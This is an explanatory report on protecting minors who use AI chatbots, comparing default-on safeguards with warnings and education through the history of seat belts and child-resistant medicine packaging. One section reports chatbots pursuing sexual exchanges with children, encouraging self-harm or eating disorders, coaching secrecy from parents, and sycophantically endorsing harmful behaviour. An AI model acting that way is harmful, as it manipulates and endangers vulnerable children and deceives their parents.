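# Default-on safeguards and user education in AI products used by minors

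## The two approaches and how to compare them

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language, and most American teenagers now use one. A chatbot company can protect children in two broad ways. It can build protections into the product and turn them on by default for every user it believes is a child. Or it can leave the product as it is, warn about the risks, offer settings that parents can turn on, and otherwise rely on education. Governments face the same choice when they write rules for chatbots. They and the companies they regulate faced it earlier with medicine bottles, cars, pension plans and social media.

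Default-on safeguards and user education differ mainly in what happens to families that do nothing. With default-on safeguards, a 14-year-old's new account starts with no romantic role-play, a daily time limit and no memory of old conversations, and a parent who finds this too strict has to loosen it. With user education, everything is available at first, the account carries a warning, and a settings page lets the parent turn on the same restrictions. If a parent reads the warning and spends ten minutes on the settings page, the two products end up much alike. A regulator has to think about everyone else, including parents who never open the page and parents who do not know the account exists.

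### What each measure asks of a family

The table lists five recurring kinds of measure, ordered from those that require the least of a family to those that require the most.

| Measure | Definition | What the family must do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Locked default | A default that the child cannot change and that only a parent, or proof of adulthood, can lift | Nothing; removing it takes a deliberate act by an adult |
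| Default-on safeguard | A protection that applies from the start unless someone acts to change it | Nothing, as long as nobody switches it off |
| Optional control | A protection that does nothing until a parent or user switches it on | Find it, set it up and keep it on |
| Warning | A label, notice or reminder that states a risk but leaves the product unchanged | Notice it and respond sensibly, each time |
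| User education | Teaching, campaigns or guidance meant to make parents or children act more safely | Learn the lesson, remember it and apply it whenever the risk comes up |

Real products mix these approaches. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places in it anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 and anyone whom its software estimates to be under 18. The estimate, called age prediction, is based on account and usage signals. This automatic placement is a default-on safeguard. The product also has optional controls. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, a parent can manage settings such as quiet hours and saved memories only after linking their account to the child's.

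California supplies examples of the other kinds. *SB 1119* (2026), a July 2026 legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill with several default settings that only a parent could change, which makes them locked defaults. It also describes existing law on companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. At least every three hours of continuing use, operators must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The reminder appears by default, but it is a warning because the child can dismiss it and keep using the chatbot unchanged.

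### Passive and active protection

The idea that protection should require as little as possible of the people it protects comes from public health. William Haddon, a physician who had worked in New York State's health department and then led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, recalled in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that he had introduced the terms "active" and "passive" in the early 1960s. Active measures require much action from individuals and passive measures require none, and Haddon treated them as the two ends of a scale. In the standard illustration, from Susan Baker and Haddon's *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974), purifying the public water supply is passive and requiring people to boil their own water is active.

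Haddon argued for the passive end on empirical grounds, writing that health agencies had consistently done better with "measures which do not require the continued, active cooperation of the public". The word "continued" is important because a vaccination takes one visit, whereas keeping children away from swimming pools during a polio epidemic takes a fresh effort every hot day.

Baker and Haddon drew most of their evidence from seat belts. In one community with two television cables, researchers ran professionally made seat belt advertisements on only one. Viewers saw the advertisements many times but wore their belts no more often than before. Carmakers then fitted 1972 models with a buzzer and light to remind people to buckle up, but these had no substantial effect either because most people found ways around them. Only the starter lock on 1974 models made a visible difference. It kept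 the car from starting until the people in front had dealt with their belts. In early results, about half of drivers in cars with the lock wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without it. Almost half still did not, and the newest models were a small share of cars on the road. Baker and Haddon preferred the airbag, which inflates in a crash regardless of what the driver has done.

The buzzer and the starter lock were both built into the car and on by default, but neither was passive in Haddon's sense, because the driver still had to do something on every trip. Similarly, a chatbot's break reminder is much closer to the buzzer than to the airbag, because the user still has to decide to take the break.

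Haddon gave priority to *proven* passive measures, so a safeguard should not be favored just because it is automatic. He also saw a place for measures aimed at individuals, but wanted to judge them by the same standard as any other measure, which was how much they reduced the problem across society. He objected to people who considered only individual responsibility. In Haddon's account, car manufacturers had for years used talk of the driver's responsibility to avoid providing better crash protection.

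The analogy is also limited because a teenager may well want what a safeguard takes away, such as romantic role-play or late-night conversation, whereas nobody wants typhoid and few drivers have a reason to disable an airbag. The teenager can also download another chatbot in a minute. A safeguard that is passive when it is switched on can therefore still depend on whether the child continues to put up with it.

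### What chatbot safeguards consist of

The safeguards themselves fall into six groups, and some are a good deal more passive than others.

Model behaviour rules govern how the chatbot talks. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the teen version of ChatGPT must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Content filters block or tone down categories of material. The teen version is more cautious with subjects such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges and unhealthy dieting. Neither safeguard requires the child to do anything. Both can fail, and TechRepublic notes that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot guarantee a suitable response every time.

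Time limits range from advice to a hard stop. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that OpenAI's break reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, while its optional "Quiet Hours" make ChatGPT unavailable. The California bill, as it stood in July 2026, would have limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Memory limits restrict what a chatbot can carry over from earlier conversations. They matter for safety because recalling what a child confided last month can help a chatbot sustain a relationship. The same bill would have required operators to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to lasting memory.

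Crisis referrals and parental alerts work only if someone acts on them. California already requires companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, but the child still has to call or text. Parents receive an alert when the system detects signs of serious risk. The child doesn't have to do anything, but a parent must have already linked the accounts, see the alert, and know how to respond.

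### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

The most reliable American figures on teenagers' chatbot use come from Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), which surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots. About three in ten used them daily, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. Use was higher among those aged 15 to 17 (68%) than among those aged 13 and 14 (57%). ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 59% of teenagers, followed by Google's Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. A default in one product can therefore reach a large share of American teenagers.

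A newer survey found higher use, starting at younger ages. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group focused on children's technology. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI chatbots, and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, including 36% of nine-year-olds. Any safeguard that relies on a truthful date of birth will miss many of these younger children.

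Most of this use is mundane. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of teenagers in the Pew survey had used chatbots to look for information and 54% for help with schoolwork. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

That last figure is in dispute. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (NPR, 2026) reports on a survey of students aged 9 to 17 by the Jed Foundation, a youth suicide prevention charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The question was broader than Pew's, which explains some of the gap. *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Jed Foundation, 2026) describes a sample of more than 5,500 students in 21 schools and districts already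 enrolled with the charity, so they do not represent the country's students. Pew's 12% is the safer national figure, though it is a year old and probably low by now.

Parents are only partly aware of their teenagers' chatbot use. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, 13 points below the share of teenagers who said they did, and another 28% were unsure. 42% of parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. In households earning under $30,000 a year, 43% of parents had raised the subject, compared with 56% in households earning $75,000 or more. 58% of parents were not OK with a teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, but a parent who disapproves still has to turn on any optional controls. Both optional controls and teaching at home depend on a parent knowing there is something to control or discuss, and the parents of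 a good many teenagers do not know.

### The harms at issue

The gravest concern is that a chatbot will encourage a child toward suicide or self-harm, or supply the means. The Assembly committee also quotes a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general relayed parents' reports of chatbots that pursued romantic or sexual exchanges with children, encouraged eating disorders, drug use or violence, and coached children to keep secrets from their parents. Other harms develop slowly. A child may come to depend on the chatbot and withdraw from friends, or may become convinced of a bad idea because the chatbot keeps agreeing with it, a tendency called sycophancy. The committee cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than human respondents.

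Reports like these establish that the harms occur, but not how often. Surveys do not settle the matter either. In the Jed Foundation's data, students who turned to AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts or attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether chatbots made students worse or whether students in distress sought them out. The psychologist Anne Maheux, who took no part in the survey, pointed to preliminary findings that both happen. Either way, the children whom safeguards most need to protect are probably over-represented among those who confide in chatbots, and an average over all teenagers can hide them.

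### A common measure

Medicine caps, pension plans and chatbots have different users and different failures, so comparing them takes a common yardstick. A simple one is

R = c × k × e − b

where R is the net proportional fall in harm among the children at risk, and

- c is the share of at-risk children whom the protection reaches;
- k is the share of those children for whom it stays in force;
- e is the proportional fall in harm where it does stay in force;
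- b is the harm added by lost care or displacement, as a share of the original harm.

This is a device for comparison, not an established law. Its main use is to keep readers from judging an approach by one impressive number. Because the first three terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the product low. The 1972 buzzer reached every driver of a new car but stayed in force for few of them, so c was high within that group and k was low. A company that announces how many teenagers it has moved into a protected mode is reporting something close to c, but not k or e.

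Circumvention lowers k. It is any act by an adult or child that stops a safeguard from applying, such as entering a false birth date or lifting a child's restriction to end an argument. The last term, b, covers harm from the lulling effect, in which people take less care because they believe a safety device has dealt with the risk, and from displacement, in which users move from a protected product to a less protected one. A teenager who leaves for another chatbot has already lowered k by giving up the protection, so b should count only the harm the new product does beyond what the old one would have done unprotected. The term is subtracted because it can affect children the safeguard never reached, for instance when parents hear that chatbots are now safe for teenagers and stop asking about them. If b is large enough, R is negative and the protection has done net harm.

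The same calculation applies to warnings and lessons. For a school lesson, c is the share of at-risk children who receive it, k the share who still act on it months later, and e the fall in harm among those who do. The calculation does not favour defaults in advance. Teaching even has one clear advantage, because children carry what they learn from one product to the next, so displacement should reduce its benefit less.

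The children counted in c and k also need weighting by risk. If the most troubled teenagers are the most likely to get round a safeguard, a plain head count will overstate how well it works. R also leaves out drawbacks such as expense, loss of privacy and the loss of useful help that a restriction may take away from a teenager who was never in danger. Haddon gave a similar caution about his own scheme for sorting safety measures, which he offered as an aid to judgement and not as "a formula or guide for action in specific cases".

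## Child-resistant packaging for prescription drugs in the United States

For nearly two decades before they required child-resistant medicine bottles, American officials tried to prevent childhood poisoning with emergency advice, labels and publicity. This history comes from *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that has enforced the packaging rules since 1973. At one point, death certificates showed about 500 deaths a year among children under five who had swallowed drugs or household products. The first poison control centre opened in Chicago in 1953 to help doctors treat children who had already swallowed something. A 1960 law required cautionary labels on hazardous household products. In 1961 Congress asked the president to proclaim a National Poison Prevention Week every March, an idea that Homer George, a Missouri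 pharmacist, had persuaded his town's mayor to adopt in 1950.

Some doctors came to doubt that publicity was enough. Robert Scherz, an army paediatrician in Tacoma, Washington, wrote that thousands of broadcasts and millions of pamphlets had done little to reduce aspirin poisonings. His papers appear in the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, *Child-Resistant Packaging of Household Substances* (1970). He cited a study of 400 families in which those with a poisoned child had stored their medicines no more carelessly than the rest. In a surprise survey he described of twelve paediatricians with young children, only one had locked up every medicine at home. During an education campaign in Charleston County, South Carolina, hospital admissions of young children fell by 23–29%, but storage habits did not clearly change and Scherz could not explain the fall. None of this was a controlled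 test of education, but it helps explain why he turned his attention to the container.

### Field trials before the law

Henri Breault, who ran the poison control centre in Windsor, Ontario, had reached the same view. According to *Child-resistant closure* (Tenenbein, 2017), ten years of failed safety education had left him disillusioned. In 1964 he founded an association of doctors, pharmacists and manufacturers, which raised US$1,500 as prize money for a better cap. Peter Hedgewick, who designed tools for the car parts industry, won from over 200 entries with the Palm N' Turn, a cap that opens only when pressed down and turned at the same time.

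Scherz tested the Palm N' Turn and two other caps on 200 children under five, with sweets inside as a reward. Each child had three minutes, then up to two demonstrations with another three minutes after each. In the end, 176 children opened an ordinary screw cap, 131 opened the tight friction cap then common on children's aspirin, many with their teeth, and only eight opened the Palm N' Turn.

The larger trial took place at Madigan General Hospital, where Scherz worked, and the neighbouring McChord Air Force Base. From May 1967, their pharmacies put all suitable prescription tablets and capsules in child-resistant containers. The pharmacies served about 100,000 servicemen, retirees and family members, most of whom used the same hospital, which made poisonings easier to count. Scherz and two colleagues compared the first year with the year before. Based on the earlier rate, they expected 49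 poisonings from the pharmacies' tablets and capsules. They found at most five from the 270,000 new containers.

The five cases show how such a cap fails. A four-year-old who had watched her mother open the bottle every night took 11 antidepressant tablets and spent a day in hospital. A two-year-old whose father had put the bottle on a high shelf climbed up to get the "rattle" and probably banged it open. In two other homes, the mother had left the cap off or tipped the tablets into her purse. The fifth child, aged seven, read the instructions. The cap works because toddlers lack skills that adults have, but by seven children have largely acquired them. A 14-year-old may be as able as a parent to use a settings page, or more able.

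The trial had no comparison group, and poisonings from everything other than prescription medicines also fell by about a third that year, from 49.0 to 32.6 per 10,000 visits to the children's clinic. Scherz and his colleagues suggested that opening the new cap reminded adults of the danger from other products, but poisonings may also have fallen for unrelated reasons. Even if the expected number of prescription poisonings is cut by the same third, to about 33, the five recorded is still a fall of 85%. The researchers also checked with civilian hospitals, paediatricians and the local poison centre and found no sign that families were taking poisoned children elsewhere.

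Later results were similar. By February 1970 the Tacoma pharmacies had dispensed 750,000 containers, and 17 had been involved in poisonings, where 149 had been expected. In six of those cases the child opened the cap, and in the other 11 an adult had defeated it. In Breault's Essex County, Ontario, pharmacists dispensed more than 2.25 million containers in three years, of which 47 were involved in poisonings. The rate was about one per 44,000 containers in Tacoma and one per 48,000 in Essex County, compared with one per 5,100 prescriptions when Tacoma used snap-top vials.

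The Tacoma trial also showed that a new default on a physical product takes time to have its full effect, because people still have the old version at home. In the first year, children were still being poisoned by drugs from snap-top vials that the trial's pharmacies had dispensed before May 1967. In the next two years, all the snap-top vials involved in poisonings came from other pharmacies.

### What the 1970 Act required

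The *Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970*, which Congress passed that December, allowed the government to require "special packaging" for one type of household product at a time. Officials first had to find that the danger to children called for it and that the packaging was technically feasible, practicable and appropriate. The requirement for oral prescription drugs took effect in 1974. The rules now cover about 30 categories of medicines and household products.

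Under the Act, special packaging must be "significantly difficult for children under five years of age to open" within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults. Congress did not require the packaging to stop every child, and it allowed adults to opt out. CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives* explains that pharmacists must use child-resistant containers for oral prescription drugs unless someone specifically requests an ordinary one. For products sold on open shelves, the U.S. Code allows ordinary packages intended for elderly or handicapped people. The child-resistant cap on a prescription bottle is therefore close to a locked default, since only an adult can decline it.

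### How the packaging test works

The government sets a test with children, and manufacturers can use any cap design that passes. The steps below come from CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015).

A testing agency recruits 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, with roughly equal numbers of boys and girls, from at least five sites. A tester takes them in pairs to a quiet spot in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester hands each child an identical package and asks them to try to open it, but may not offer a reward or call the test a game. The children have five minutes and may talk, copy each other, and bang or pry at the package. If they get bored, the tester gently encourages them to continue.

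If either child has not succeeded, the tester then opens another package in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. Before giving the children another five minutes to try, the tester tells any child who has not yet used their teeth that they may. Afterwards, the tester warns the children never to open such packages when alone.

A package has to meet one limit for the first five minutes and another for the full ten. If the first 50 children give a clear result, testing stops. If not, the agency adds more children in groups of 50, up to a total of 200.

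| Children tested so far | Opened in first 5 minutes: pass | Fail | Opened in full 10 minutes: pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

The limits on how many children may open the package are proportionately stricter for a small group because chance affects its result more. For all 200 children, the limits match the pass marks in CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, under which at least 85% of children must fail to open the package within five minutes and at least 80% within ten. For blister packs, a child counts as having opened the package after getting at either a harmful number of tablets or more than eight, whichever is lower.

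The separate adult test uses 100 people aged 50 to 70, half of them 60 or older and 70% of them women. They get only the printed instructions a customer would see. Each has five minutes to open and close one package, then one minute to open and properly close a second. At least 90% must succeed. An adult who cannot open the first package then tries two ordinary caps, and the tester does not count anyone who cannot manage those either.

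The original adult panel was aged 18 to 45. The commission found that many older people could not open packages that had passed, and that children were getting into their grandparents' drugs. It announced a panel of older adults in the *Federal Register* (1995), and the change took effect in 1998. Adults are more likely to leave a cap off if it is too hard to open, so the adult test also protects children.

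A package can pass even if a fifth of the children tested open it. The test is stricter than this suggests, because the test children are older, and probably more capable, than most of those at risk. Of the children under five whom American emergency departments treated for poisoning in 2023, 65% were one or two years old. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, describes child-resistant containers as mainly a way to delay a child until an adult can step in. It also reports that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances kept in compliant packaging. That share doesn't show that the packaging is useless, because if nearly every bottle in the country had such a cap, nearly every remaining poisoning would involve one.

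### Rodgers's national estimate

Scherz and Breault had cooperative pharmacists in two communities, while Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, estimated the requirement's effect nationwide. The commission describes this as its own study, so the regulator was assessing its own rule. Rodgers calculated the annual rate at which children under five died from accidentally swallowing oral prescription drugs from 1964 to 1992, using ten years of data from before the requirement and 19 years under it.

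Comparing the two periods directly would have been misleading. Americans' consumption of prescription drugs had changed, and with it the number of bottles within a child's reach. Childhood had also been getting safer in general. Rodgers therefore used a time-series regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor relates to a yearly figure while allowing for others. A simplified version of such a model is

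m = α − βP + γD + δS + error

where m is the death rate in a given year, and

- α is a constant;
- P is 0 before the packaging requirement and 1 once it is in force;
- D is the consumption of oral prescription drugs;
- S is the long-term trend in child safety, which the commission describes as the decline in accidental child deaths from all causes;
- γ and δ measure how the death rate moves with D and S.

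Rodgers estimated that, after adjusting for the other factors in the model, child-resistant packaging was associated with a fall of 1.40 deaths per million children a year (β; 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.95). Over 19 years, that is about 460 fewer deaths, or 24 a year. The death rate was about 45% lower than the model projected without the requirement, or roughly 1.7 per million instead of 3.1. Converting the confidence interval in the same way gives a range of about 280 to 640 fewer deaths, so the effect is clearly above zero, but its size is quite uncertain.

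In the notation introduced earlier, 45% is an estimate of R for one kind of harm. It accounts for homes with ordinary caps, bottles left open, and any extra deaths that occurred because parents trusted the cap and became more careless with prescription drugs. It leaves out any extra deaths from products without a cap.

The figure is about half the reduction in the Tacoma trial, but Scherz counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. Coverage was also probably lower nationally than in the trial, which was run by enthusiasts and so likely overstates what a mandate achieves. Patients could ask for ordinary caps, and in a 1986 survey of 2,015 accidental ingestions, the commission found that some pharmacists did not know the law required child-resistant ones.

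### Why the raw count overstates the effect

The commission also publishes a count of children under five who die from accidental poisoning. These figures for selected years are from Bragg (2025), *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per million children under five |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 216 | 12.64 |
| 1973 | 149 | 8.85 |
| 1974 | 135 | 8.20 |
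| 1980 | 73 | 4.47 |
| 1992 | 42 | 2.15 |
| 2000 | 28 | 1.48 |
| 2018 | 17 | 0.86 |
| 2021 | 59 | 3.13 |
| 2022 | 97 | 5.23 |
| 2023 | 90 | 4.87 |

The Act likely explains only part of the fall in deaths from 216 to 17. If deaths had stayed at the 1972 level, about 2,800 more children would have died between 1974 and 1992, which is six times Rodgers's estimate. Safer packaging does explain part of the difference, because the count also covers household chemicals and non-prescription medicines, some of which had safer packaging too. The commission's larger figure of more than 900 lives saved, for instance, includes a separate and disputed estimate for aspirin.

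Much of the rest of the decline continued an earlier trend. Scherz cited 379 deaths from swallowed poisons among under-fives in 1965, so the number had fallen by more than two-fifths before 1972. It then dropped by 81 between 1972 and 1974, too early for caps on prescription drugs to have done much. Starting the comparison in 1972 also makes the Act look more effective than it was, because deaths fell by almost a third in the following year alone.

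The count itself has problems. Qin (2020), in *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018*, warns that officials changed the system for classifying causes of death in 1979 and 1999, so figures from before and after the 1999 change should be compared carefully. The totals can also include deaths from illegal drugs, food poisoning and wild mushrooms. Qin did not examine the death certificates, and so could not tell what share of the deaths child-resistant packaging might have prevented.

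### How strong the causal claim is

Rodgers's controls remove some of these problems, but no statistical model could replace a comparison group of similar children whose medicines kept the old caps. No such group existed because the requirement applied nationwide at once. The estimated effect of packaging could therefore include the effect of anything else that made prescription drugs less deadly to small children after 1974 and did not follow the general trend in accidents.

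Changes other than packaging may also have reduced child poisoning deaths. The United States and Canada had about 600 poison control centres by 1970, and better advice or treatment can save a child who has already swallowed the tablets. Doctors may have switched to drugs that are less dangerous in overdose, and controlling for the amount consumed would not account for that. Manufacturers had also agreed to put fewer children's aspirin tablets in each bottle. *Prevention of unintentional injuries in children under five years* reports that the World Health Organization rated packaging laws as effective in 2008, but gave the same rating to poison centres, non-lethal pack sizes and removing the poison altogether.

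Other errors could have lowered the estimate instead. Military pharmacies and some others were already using the new caps before 1974, which would have reduced the earlier death rate and made the requirement look less effective. Some pharmacists ignored the rule afterwards, so the estimate reflects incomplete compliance and probably understates what the caps could do.

The strongest evidence that the caps saved lives is that different kinds of studies agree. In Scherz's laboratory test, children who could open ordinary caps could not open the new one. Poisonings from the new containers were rare in two communities in different countries, and in most of those cases an adult had used the container improperly. National deaths then fell further than drug consumption and general safety trends would predict. Better treatment could explain lower deaths, but not why fewer children in Tacoma swallowed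 the tablets. It is therefore unlikely that the caps had no effect, but it is much harder to say whether they reduced national deaths by 45%, 30% or 55%. The government could have measured this more easily by requiring the caps in some states a year or two before others.

### What kills young children now

After a long decline, deaths rose from 17 in 2018 to 97 in 2022, then edged down to 90 in 2023. Bragg attributes 66 of the 2023 deaths to narcotics and hallucinogens, twice as many as in 2021. Opioids are the main concern. *Describing Fatal Poisonings Among Infants and Young Children*, by a researcher at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, examined 731 poisoning deaths of children under five in 40 states. Opioids made up 24% of the substances involved in 2005 and 52% in 2018.

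This is only partly a failure of packaging. Prescription opioids must come in child-resistant containers, but illegal ones do not, and the official category combines the two. A cap also can't stop an adult from giving a child a drug on purpose. CHOP's Center for Injury Research and Prevention reports that 18% of the deaths with known circumstances were deliberate. In 80% of cases with available data, someone was supervising the child, so advice to watch children more closely also has limits.

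Opioids do not account for the whole increase, since deaths outside the narcotics category also rose, from 7 in 2018 to 24 in 2023. These numbers are small and vary from year to year, but they are a reason not to assume the older problem has gone away.

Children still get hold of ordinary medicines very often. Emergency departments treated an estimated 67,000 children under five for accidental poisoning in 2023. Blood pressure drugs were the most common product, followed by dietary supplements and the painkiller acetaminophen. Hospitals sent 81% of the children home after treatment.

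The latest national figures on young children are from 2023. CPSC's *Pediatric Poisonings*, the newest report on the commission's list, dates from March 2025 but its data end in 2023, as do those in a more recent study by Geiger, Shahmohammadi Arani and colleagues (2026), *Trends in opioid-, alcohol-, and drug-related mortality among US children*. Overdose deaths among Americans of all ages have since dropped sharply. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* reports a provisional fall of 25% in the year to March 2025. Deaths among small children may also have fallen, since many of them involve drugs that adults bring into the home, but there is no national count yet to confirm this.

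## Aspirin caps, parental care and adults who defeat the packaging

Aspirin had to carry a child-resistant cap from 1972, two years before prescription drugs, and researchers have disagreed about whether the caps did any good. The best-known sceptic, the economist W. Kip Viscusi, reported in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) that poisonings from capped products showed no downward shift after the rule, and that poisonings from related products without caps rose. He attributed this partly to parents taking less care once they had the caps, which he called a lulling effect.

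### Why a cap could make parents less careful

Keeping medicine away from a toddler takes steady effort, because someone has to put the bottle back on the high shelf after every dose. Parents do this because a lapse could poison the child. A safety cap makes each lapse less dangerous, so the same effort prevents less harm, and parents may reasonably put some of it into other things.

On its own, this response would probably reduce the benefit of a cap without eliminating it. Viscusi's case rests on three further problems. Parents may wrongly think the cap is childproof. They may leave the cap off because it is awkward, and an open bottle is easier for a child to get into than one with an ordinary cap. And parents who stop worrying about the aspirin may also stop worrying about the bottle next to it, which has no safety cap.

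Some invented numbers show how these problems could add up. Suppose an aspirin bottle is within a toddler's reach on 10 days out of 100, and that on each of those days the toddler has a 50% chance of opening an ordinary cap and a 10% chance of opening a safety cap. On average, the child gets into the aspirin five times with the ordinary cap and once with the safety cap. If the parents relax because of the safety cap and leave the bottle within reach on 30 days, the average rises to three, which is still better than five. If they also leave the cap off on three of those days, it rises to nearly six, slightly worse than with the ordinary cap. If a painkiller with an ordinary cap is kept on the same shelf, the child also gets into that 15 times instead of five.

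In the earlier notation, leaving a cap off lowers k, and careless storage raises b. Viscusi claims that for aspirin these two effects cancelled the entire benefit of the caps.

### What Viscusi found, and what others say he found

Child poisonings had been falling gradually since the 1950s, according to a summary of the research in Hood (1990), *Let the Market Protect Consumer Safety*, so a lower aspirin rate after 1972 was not by itself evidence that the rule worked. Viscusi tested whether the rate fell below its existing trend and found no significant evidence that it did. Meanwhile, poisonings of under-fives by painkillers of all kinds rose from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 per 1,000 in 1980. Viscusi thought a general loss of parental caution caused much of this rise, but acknowledged that he could not separate the rule's effect from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

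Some popular accounts misreport these poisonings as deaths. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* says Viscusi estimated that an additional 3,500 children died each year. That figure cannot be right, because accidental poisoning of every kind killed 216 American children under five in 1972. Swallowed poisons killed 55 in 1983, according to the Centers for Disease Control's 1987 report *Unintentional Ingestions of Prescription Drugs in Children Under Five Years Old*.

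The figure of 3,500 makes sense as a count of poisonings, very few of which would have been fatal. The country had 16 or 17 million children under five, so a rise of 0.4 per 1,000 means about 6,500 more painkiller poisonings a year, and 3,500 is a little over half of that. So the claim probably began as an estimate that the rule caused about half of the increase.

Rubin (1991), an economist who had worked at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, made a more careful version of the claim in *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety?*, writing only that the aspirin caps "may have increased the number of deaths". But deaths of under-fives from aspirin and its substitutes fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978, according to CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children* (1983). Rubin could still be right if deaths would have fallen further without the caps, but Viscusi's poisoning figures don't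 show that they would have.

### The evidence in favour of the caps

Clarke and Walton (1979), in *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children*, reached the opposite conclusion from Viscusi. They used poison centre reports and national health statistics to compare how often under-fives swallowed aspirin before the rule and two to three years after it. They estimated that the caps reduced cases by 45–55% for children's aspirin and 40–45% for other aspirin. *Child-resistant containers now* reports that Britain made such containers compulsory for painkillers in 1975 and that child poisonings fell there too.

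CDC reported that between 1974 and 1981, annual emergency department visits by under-fives who had swallowed a product required to have a safety cap fell from 48,000 to 34,000. Visits for products without that requirement rose from 51,000 to 56,000. A lulling effect would produce such a rise, although growth in the number of young children explains part of it. Even if lulling caused the entire rise, total annual visits still fell by 9,000.

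Another CDC report gave a rate for regulated products of 5.7 visits per 1,000 children in 1973, which is hard to reconcile with the rate of 2.9 for 1974 in the first set of figures. Officials evidently sorted the products differently. Still, both sets show a large fall in the rate for regulated products and a very small rise for the rest.

In a separate 2002 study of aspirin deaths from 1958 to 1990, Rodgers found that the caps were associated with a 34% lower death rate among young children, after adjusting for other influences. That amounts to about 90 deaths prevented, or roughly five a year. CPSC's earlier *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* credits the caps with preventing up to 0.88 aspirin deaths per million children a year, about three times the rate that 90 deaths would imply.

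### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. Swallowing one tablet and swallowing forty may both count as poisonings, but a child who swallows forty is far more likely to die. A cap that only slows children down could therefore save lives without changing the number of poisonings much.

Aspirin bottles also got smaller at almost the same time as the caps were introduced. Palmisano (1981), in *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children*, recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to put no more than 25 tablets in a bottle of flavoured children's aspirin, and settled for 36. A smaller bottle limits how much a child can swallow, though it doesn't stop the child from opening it. Between 1972 and 1975, aspirin deaths among under-fives fell by 63%, while reported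 cases of swallowing aspirin fell by only 41%. Cases were evidently becoming less deadly, so the caps may account for only part of the fall in deaths.

Counts of poisonings have a different weakness: they depend on someone reporting each case. Palmisano warned that the reports poison centres sent to the national clearinghouse were unverified, incomplete and "capricious". According to CDC, the centres' reports of young children swallowing aspirin or its substitutes fell by 65% after the Act. This fall is hard to reconcile with Viscusi's rising rate for painkillers, which suggests that the result depends heavily on whose count one uses.

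As with prescription drugs, the estimated effect of the caps depends on the baseline. Palmisano reports that the death rate from poisoning among preschool children held steady at 2.3 per 100,000 from 1953 to 1963, then fell to 1.7 in the mid-1960s and about 1.4 by 1972. Projecting that later decline forward leaves little for the caps to explain. In *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons*, CPSC advertised a 72% fall in aspirin deaths since 1972 without accounting for the earlier decline. Rodgers's adjusted figure is less than half as large. Clarke and Walton's comparison covered only a few years, so their estimate may include some of the earlier trend.

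Finally, families were moving from aspirin to acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol. Children in a household that switched could no longer poison themselves with aspirin but could with acetaminophen, even if their parents were as careful as before. The switch would make the aspirin caps look more effective than they were in any study that did not adjust for sales, and it would increase poisonings from other painkillers in a way that looks like lulling.

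*Trends in Childhood Poisoning* (McIntire, Angle and colleagues, 1983) found a pattern that fits both explanations. Among 273 treated poisonings at three centres, the share involving aspirin-type drugs fell from 19% in 1970 to 11% in 1980, while the share involving other medicines rose from 45% to 68%. But shares add up to 100%, so the share for other medicines could rise even if no more children were swallowing them.

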